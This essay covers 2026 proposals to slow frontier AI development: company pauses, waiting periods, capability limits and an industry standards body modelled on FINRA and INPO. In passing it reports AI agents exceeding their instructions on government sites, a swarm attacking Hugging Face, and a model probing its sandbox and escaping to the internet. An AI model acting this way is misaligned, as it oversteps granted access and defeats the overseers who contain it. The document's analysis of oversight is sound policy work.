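In late September OpenAI halted training of its latest models again. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. In one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI has since linked the September pause to another incident, in which a model got round its security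 safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. This was its second halt in three months. Both times OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and no competitor had promised to wait.

### Amodei's three steps

In an essay on recursive self-improvement, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house research institute, said the company would slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. This offer required nothing of Anthropic as long as nobody could verify that the others had slowed down.

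Amodei went further in September and gave two reasons for changing his mind about pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of agents had pursued a goal nobody gave them in the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

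He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access, a place inside the company.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support.
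3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally and has since begun working with such evaluators. This makes its conditional offer more credible, because a company that planned to race in secret would take a risk by letting outsiders in. The second and third steps depend on other people.

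The slowdown Amodei describes would give companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Development would not halt, and he expects progress to "still seem fast".

### Replies to the plan

OpenAI was already moving toward a similar position. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that developers might need to slow down as AI automated more research and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Altman also called for a slowdown, and told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. OpenAI's own idea of pacing, described in October in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, combined "collective action among frontier labs" with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier.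 The company promised concrete proposals soon.

Musk's September plan for rivals to test each other's models would slow a launch only if a rival raised an alarm. Google DeepMind's Hassabis had already said in January that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined.

Donald Trump rejected the idea. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, he agreed to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes". Condon quotes him as saying that people wanted to stop American progress because the US was leading China "by a lot". His objection applies to the second step as well as the third, since Amodei expects companies to need government support to coordinate even at home.

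Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

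### Five principles for a law

On November 30 Amodei published the second part of his essay, which turns the plan into an outline for American legislation. Amodei proposes five principles:

1. Risk assessments. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they begin to train it or to use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
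3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Pacing the frontier. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes this as blocking models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

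The first three would tell outsiders what a company is doing, while the fourth and fifth would slow it down. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would not let a company escape liability for harm by showing that it had obeyed the new rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a detailed and often critical commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both of those points.

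Amodei again rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

### What a waiting period does

AI companies have used AI to improve AI for years, for example by having models write code that filters training data. Amodei uses the term "full recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt this. To separate it from what companies already do, he suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially.

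Having to wait before using a new model delays a company's research by an amount that depends on how much the model helps. Suppose the new model lets the company's researchers work s times as fast as the old one did. During a wait of w days, they do work that would have taken w/s days with the new model, so the wait delays them by w(1 − 1/s) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
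|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

A wait delays a company more when its models contribute more to its research. The delay ranges from almost nothing for a company whose models contribute little to nearly the whole wait, with each new model, for a company close to full self-improvement. A wait also limits how many times a year one model can build the next. A 90-day wait allows about four at most, and a 14-day wait allows about 26, which is hardly a limit.

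Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the delay will apply after the company trains each model that "advances the frontier". Amodei has said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a much more detailed model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. A 14-day wait by companies throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a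 half to five months. The estimates are very uncertain. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, and called this generous.

It is generous because Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could upgrade its research model slightly every week and argue that no single upgrade was significant. A workable law would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed the wait, so that small gains add up.

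The big advantage of a waiting period over a ban on training or release is that the company can still sell the model. It gives up some speed in research but keeps its revenue, so it has less reason to resist the rule or cheat. But customers may include other AI developers. If Anthropic sells a model during its own 14-day waiting period, only its terms of service stop a rival from using the model for research while Anthropic's staff wait. A law that bound every developer would prohibit that use.

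### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security before training the next generation, and needed time to get there. Unlike both of OpenAI's delays, this one did not follow an incident, so it is better evidence that a company can resist a race to the bottom.

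How much Anthropic gave up is less clear. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the company's lead were three months, six weeks would be about half of it. But its other research continued, and Lifland's median estimate is that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because the next product may arrive weeks later while the research behind it hardly slows. Investors weren't alarmed, as Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

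Some coverage overstated the step. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but the six-week delay applies to the start of pretraining.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover would be egregious and that someone inside would expose it. A third pointed to other sacrifices Anthropic had made. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others. That would be a large sacrifice to make for a fake pause.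 Outsiders can't tell how much pretraining Anthropic would have done in those six weeks without the pause.

### OpenAI's limits without numbers

Later the same day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up human control. They proposed that developers share two principles: "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a rule that developers must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

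OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gives the N words of a passage probabilities p₁, …, p_N, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ). A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

Companies could easily compare their models' perplexity scores if they agreed on the text and the method. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss the gains that matter. OpenAI seems to recognize this, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

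Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the statement doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which could stop a developer if somebody independent judged the safeguards, but it fairly describes what OpenAI has committed itself to so far. The company has promised to resume paused work only when it is confident in its safeguards, and it has said what it would like every developer to agree to. It has not announced a waiting period like Anthropic's or a level of capability at which it will stop.

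### Done alone, proposed or agreed

The two companies' statements appeared on the same day and used similar language, which makes it easy to mistake them for an agreement.

| Measure | What triggers it | What ends it | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a test | Work meets safety thresholds | Developers, an auditor or the law | Proposed in 2023 |
| The 2023 letter | A date | At least six months pass | Developers, or else governments | No company paused |
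| OpenAI's September pause | Incidents with its models | OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | OpenAI | Done alone |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A higher internal safety standard | A review in January | Anthropic | Under way, alone |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A model that advances the frontier | 14 days pass | Anthropic | Adopted alone, as an experiment |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer | A government agency | Proposed for law |
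| Amodei's pacing rule | A capability threshold | Safety and security catch up | The government | Proposed for law |
| OpenAI's shared limits | A capability threshold | Developers demonstrate safeguards | Not stated | Proposed to other developers |

None of these is an agreement between companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing a standards body, which could one day run such an agreement. The closest example of a coordinated pause so far may be in cryptography, where several companies reportedly stopped related work after a dangerous discovery, much as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. But the NSA reportedly requested the pause, and the companies have not said publicly that they promised each other anything.

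### What should trigger a slowdown

Companies can easily verify some triggers, such as a date or an amount of computing power, but these track danger only roughly. A capability threshold tracks danger better but is easier to dispute, because a test may miss an ability or a company may read an ambiguous result in its own favour. In August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, it took the careful approach and treated the uncertainty as a reason to slow down. A written agreement would need to require the same, because otherwise a developer could keep going until someone proved that its model was dangerous.

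Lifland doubts that anyone can yet judge reliably how dangerous a model is, given the state of risk assessment, and prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Inspectors could check a cap without having to agree on the danger. But a cap would also slow harmless research, and a company that found a more efficient method could make faster progress within it. Still, rivals who distrust each other will probably find a crude rule they can check more useful at first than a precise one they will dispute. Capability tests could then trigger stricter limits.

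Incidents are the worst trigger to rely on for a pause, although they led to both of OpenAI's pauses. An incident reveals a problem only after the model has caused trouble, and a company that will have to stop after reporting an incident has a reason not to look for one.

### What should end it

A pause of fixed length is easy to enforce, and rivals know when they will be free to compete again, but it ends whether or not the safeguards are ready. A pause that lasts until a model is safe may go on for years, and everyone has to accept somebody's judgement of when it is over.

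Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks for its latest frontier model, with a possible extension "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Amodei, quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Combining a minimum length with a condition is sensible, but a rival couldn't rely on this arrangement because the extension depends on Anthropic's own satisfaction. In a shared pause, the companies would need to write down the tests for ending it before it began, when none of them knew whose model would be ready first.

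### Who should decide

Each company currently decides for itself when to end a pause, while its customers and investors have reasons to want the pause to end. The company also knows the most about its models, so an outside judge would need good access to them.

Amodei would give the final decision to government, under a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secretive judgements. In June, officials acted without such a process when they abruptly told his company to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Lifland thinks that disputed judgements are unavoidable but still supports giving government this power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. But the power achieves nothing if the government in office doesn't want to use it, and Trump has said that he doesn't want to slow down.

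OpenAI leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but does not name an institution that would make the decision. It has also argued for an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Such a body could bind companies in several countries, but only if their governments first agreed to create it.

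### Would the time be wasted?

A pause might not make anyone safer, because companies could spend it improving products, or safety researchers could fail to solve the problem. Amodei replies that the situation has changed since 2023, because today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He calls them an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

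Lifland agrees that time is valuable but thinks it will take many years to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. The US doesn't lead China by many years, so he concludes that slowing down at home won't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research but go as slowly as the US could without losing.

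The disagreement is mainly about how hard alignment is, which nobody can settle today. Slowing down helps whether alignment is hard or easy, but only if the safety teams keep working. Anthropic's staff transfers are the best evidence that at least one company intends to use the time for safety work.

### Would the leader profit?

A freeze would help leading companies keep their advantage, so they have more reason to favor it than companies trying to catch up. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic had one of the two strongest models on sale when he published the second essay.

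Which developer a pause holds back most depends on the rule. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a capability scale, a follower scores 85, and each gains 5 points a month. If everyone stops training for six months, the follower is still 15 points behind. If the rule forbids anyone to pass 100 without proven safeguards, the leader has to stop and the follower draws level in three months. A capability threshold therefore holds back the leader most, at least until others reach it. A waiting period works similarly, because it delays whoever has the new model.

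Safety requirements can also protect the leader because a rich company can more easily pay for tests and audits. A threshold set near the frontier would spare smaller developers most of that cost. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, and that its standards are too low to make up for this. A pause that Anthropic keeps even when it is ahead would address part of his criticism.

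### Would chips and algorithms catch up?

While companies hold back their largest training runs, chips get cheaper and researchers find more efficient methods. When the pause ends, a company could train a much stronger model than it could have at the start, so capabilities might jump.

Suppose better chips and algorithms together let a company get four times as much from the same budget each year. It would get about 17% more after a six-week pause, twice as much after six months, and sixteen times as much after two years. So this objection is minor for short delays like Anthropic's but serious for long ones.

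The jump would skip the models in between, which give safety researchers warning of what is coming, though it wouldn't take the company further than it would have gone without the pause. Developers could avoid skipping models by lifting the limit in stages and testing at each one. Limiting research as well as training would also help, because many new algorithms come from experiments that need a lot of computing power. Lifland expects Anthropic's delay to gain little time because it lets the company's other research continue, so he would rather cap the research itself.

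## A standards body run by the industry

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to slow down. Rivals could rely on such decisions more easily if someone else applied the same tests to every developer. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a body that might do this, without government oversight. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its backers hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

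The Authority would be a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its own members. The original idea was closer to a government regulator.

### The July proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier-class, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt.

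At first, developers would voluntarily submit their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to bypass its safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before going on sale in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown by developers if the danger became serious enough.

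The thirty-day review is about as long as the extra month that the testers wanted in the example of a race to the bottom. But while the review is voluntary, a company that skips it can launch a month earlier than a rival that doesn't, so the compulsory stage would do the most to stop a race.

The proposal was popular with people who rarely agree. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful, and that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, preferred it to direct government regulation. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a government agency that could block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board.

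### How the plan lost its government overseer

For a while the White House seemed likely to adopt the idea. By July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would oversee the new body. Kahn attributes this to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources.

Officials drafted an executive order, but it didn't win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). According to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, this was because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips most developers train on, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the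 government went further.

The companies have confirmed only part of this. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported. Reports of the Authority's name, launch date and functions, and of the decision to go ahead without the government, rely on unnamed sources.

On September 29 Trump met the heads of the leading companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).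 Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed new AI regulation, so their companies' signatures suggest either that they had changed their minds or that the commitment requires little of the companies.

By early December the three companies had not publicly announced the Authority's launch, its leaders or its members, and the year-end target looked doubtful.

### The Authority's four jobs

The planners want the Authority to support outside testing of models before release. Each company now chooses its own tests and passing mark, so customers and rivals can't easily compare the results. Shared tests would fix this, as long as developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Hassabis wanted his standards body to write tests that developers never see, and to update its evaluations about every three months at first.

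Even a good test before release comes too late for some dangers. In July OpenAI described an unreleased model that was instructed to post a result on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while working in a sandbox that cut it off from the wider internet. As Kahn recounts, the model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then used them to get out and post the result. To prevent an escape like this, tests would have to begin before a company used a model internally.

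The Authority would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. Their effect would depend on how they defined an incident. If they covered only events that hurt somebody outside the company, OpenAI would probably not have had to report its model's escape. If they covered any escape from a sandbox, every developer would have to report its escapes, and the others could check whether their sandboxes had the same weakness. It's unclear who would receive the reports. Sending them only to other developers would largely duplicate the Frontier Model Forum's channel, while publishing them would also inform customers and courts.

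Another job is to turn the companies' earlier promises into specific practices. This may be the most useful of the four jobs, because the companies have already made the promises and the main complaint is that nobody can check them. A promise to let outsiders attack a model before release could become a rule that an approved team gets the final version for at least two weeks, with some safeguards relaxed. An auditor could confirm compliance from access logs.

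Finally, the Authority would set qualifications for auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The companies may therefore have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled who is qualified.

But if the companies pay for the Authority, they will be paying the body that decides who may audit them. American accountants once supervised their own auditing in a similar way. In 2002, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress gave the job to a new board under the SEC.

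Some of the people being considered for the Authority's top posts also have conflicts of interest. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Few people know more about testing AI models, but METR might want the Authority's certification, and OpenAI would have to meet its standards. They could step aside from decisions about their own organisations. For senior management, the working group has discussed Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. 李 notes that the group had not yet approached everyone on its list, though 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026) reports that the companies had contacted Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

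### A judge as well as a forum

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Google's 2023 announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, lists the Forum's tasks as advancing safety research and evaluations and building a public library of solutions. The Forum helps companies learn from each other but doesn't grade them. The Authority would write standards and someone else would check compliance, so a member could fail.

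One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that the new body would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation. The suspicion is reasonable, but the Authority could disprove it by publishing a bad result about one of its founders.

### Who tests, and who has to join

The US government already tests frontier models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists CAISI's pre-release testing among the existing building blocks of a safety framework. The Authority's planners haven't decided whether to run their own tests. Some think CAISI lacks the resources to test increasingly complicated models and want to supplement its tests, according to 李.

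CAISI has also been unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn writes that CAISI is believed to have lost influence in power struggles within the administration. An industry body could offer higher salaries and buy more computing power. But CAISI doesn't depend on the companies for money, and government specialists are better placed to judge whether a model would help build a weapon, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret. It would make sense for CAISI to keep the national security tests and for the Authority to concentrate on the rest, such as tests for deception and sandbox escapes.

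Membership is also undecided. 李 reports that the planners don't expect to assess Meta or many developers of open-weight models in the first round, though a model that crossed the Authority's capability threshold could come under its standards later. The Authority would choose the benchmarks that define the threshold, so it would also decide which of its founders' competitors to assess.

### What FINRA has that the Authority lacks

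The model for both plans is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can reduce or cancel its penalties.

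| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Nobody at first, then every developer selling a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Loss of the US market, once the tests are compulsory | Not announced |
| Government overseer | The SEC | A federal body | None |
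| Board | More public members than industry members | Independent majority | Not announced |

Brokers pay FINRA's fines because FINRA could otherwise expel them, and the law would then stop them from dealing with the public. An AI developer that didn't want to pay a fine could resign from the Authority and keep selling its model.

The founders could partly make up for this by agreeing by contract to pay penalties, and large customers or insurers could insist on models that meet the Authority's standards. But a company could still leave when its contract ran out, and would be most tempted to when it had a big lead to protect.

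The Authority would also have very few members. FINRA can expel one of its thousands of member firms and lose little in fees. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the Authority's costs equally, the Authority would lose a third of its budget by expelling one of them.

### How well FINRA disciplines brokers

Even with its legal powers, FINRA has a mixed record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to warn investors off high-risk firms by labelling them "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, but SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities cases, so it has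 some interest in finding fault.

Research on brokers and other financial advisers found a similar pattern. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the records of every registered adviser in the US from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another in the industry within a year. The study counted some settled complaints as misconduct, so not everyone in the 7% had necessarily done wrong. FINRA also shares responsibility for discipline with the SEC and state regulators. Still, many repeat offenders kept working even though FINRA had the power to bar them. The economists could do this study only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, a practice the Authority would do well to copy.

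Low fines would be an even bigger problem in AI. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by skipping a test and launching a month early, and the Authority would catch half of such violations. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. In 2021 FINRA fined the brokerage Robinhood $57 million, which was FINRA's largest fine up to then. AI developers would have to agree to a fine more than 17 times as large.

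### Whose interests would it serve?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, questions who drafts them, who has a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting." Gomez competes with these companies, but the worry is an old one. Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. A standards body that those companies set up, pay for and staff would likely serve their interests from the start.

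An independent majority on the board would help, provided the founders couldn't remove its members after an unwelcome decision. An exemption for weaker models wouldn't help a small company that reached the frontier, which is when it would begin to threaten the founders.

Rules that look neutral could exclude developers of open-weight models in particular. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would work with the standards body to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release. Google can do this by changing a model on its own servers, but an open-weight developer can't change copies that others have already downloaded. If the companies writing the standards mostly sell access to models on their servers, they might treat their way of controlling a model as the only safe one.

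The founders could fairly reply that a flaw nobody can fix is a real danger. The best answer is probably to set standards for results, such as whether an attacker can get useful help from a model, and let developers choose how to meet them. Testers could examine an open-weight model after removing its safeguards, as an attacker would. Some open models would still fail, but for being dangerous rather than for being open. Open-weight developers also need seats on the board, as Hassabis suggested, so that someone who understands the difference takes part in drafting the rules.

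### A substitute for law?

Other critics fear that self-regulation will replace legislation. According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Stan also counts the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among the critics of letting the industry police itself. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, along with independent audits. He was responding to Hassabis's plan, which at least had a compulsory second stage. His objection is stronger against the Authority, which leaves out the government and can't make its own tests compulsory.

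At a G7 meeting earlier in the summer, companies had offered to share the work of oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the offer, provided that they and civil society help write the standards and that somebody can enforce them. As reported, the Authority meets neither condition.

Some evidence suggests that the companies don't want to avoid legislation altogether. Stan reports that they first sought a body with federal oversight. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a federal law that goes further than California's and New York's, and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its proposal. But a company that sincerely wants a law can still benefit from the delay if a voluntary body makes politicians feel less need to pass one. Trump's remark about companies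 policing each other shows how easily that could happen.

So far the plan hasn't stopped members of Congress from proposing regulation. By December 4 they had put forward three serious proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two rely on independent organisations to check developers, so they would need auditing standards like those the Authority intends to write. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators do the testing, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. If it became law in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

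An industry body could start testing long before a new regulator is ready, and the regulator could then take over whatever tests and auditing rules had worked. The body's founders could answer much of the criticism by committing now to hand over testing and auditing at that point, and by publishing its test results in the meantime.

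## What other industries' safety cooperation achieved

Rivals in other industries have made themselves safer by cooperating. The clearest successes are among nuclear utilities and airlines, which were backed by a regulator. DNA manufacturers have achieved less without one. Cooperation has also gone wrong. Carmakers on two continents used it to hold back cleaner exhausts, according to the authorities that brought cases against them, and an advertisers' group with common standards on harmful content closed two days after a lawsuit was filed.

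### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and enforce its own standards, on top of stricter regulation. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose board consisted mainly of their own chief executives.

INPO's most important work is inspection. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies, reported that about 20 people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took a week or two to write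 and review their report. INPO passed on useful lessons to the other plants without naming the one it had inspected.

INPO also gave each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

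INPO has no legal authority over utilities, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Utilities comply partly because a bad grade is embarrassing and partly because it raises their insurance premiums. They insure their plants through a company they own together, which sees the grades and charges well-run plants less. The insurer would probably drop a utility that left INPO.

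Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any plant, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the utilities acted so fast.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can order them to shut down, backs up the peer pressure exerted by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). From 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO complained repeatedly to the owner, but this had little effect for more than two years, until its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

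### How much credit INPO deserves

By 2010 American nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and their radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

It's hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Even NEI, the industry's trade association, credits both INPO and the NRC's shift towards concentrating on the biggest risks in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*. INPO and the NRC also both failed to notice that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers discovered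 in 2002. Still, INPO probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, because it examines matters that the NRC mostly leaves alone, such as how well a utility's head office is run.

INPO keeps its reports secret because it thinks staff would be less candid if the public could read them. The NRC's inspectors at each plant must read them but may not take copies. GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway. AI developers that share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum face the same choice between candour and public access, but no regulator reads their reports.

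The AI industry resembles nuclear power in that few outsiders can judge the technology, and one bad accident could turn the public against every company. But unlike nuclear operators, AI developers don't insure each other. Anthropic and Google didn't have to pay for the damage when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A mutual insurer would give each developer a financial interest in how carefully the others test, and might discipline them better than fines that a standards body would struggle to collect.

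INPO is also much better funded than anything the AI companies jointly run. Its budget for 2010 alone was $99 million, about ten times the Forum's initial $10 million for outside safety research.

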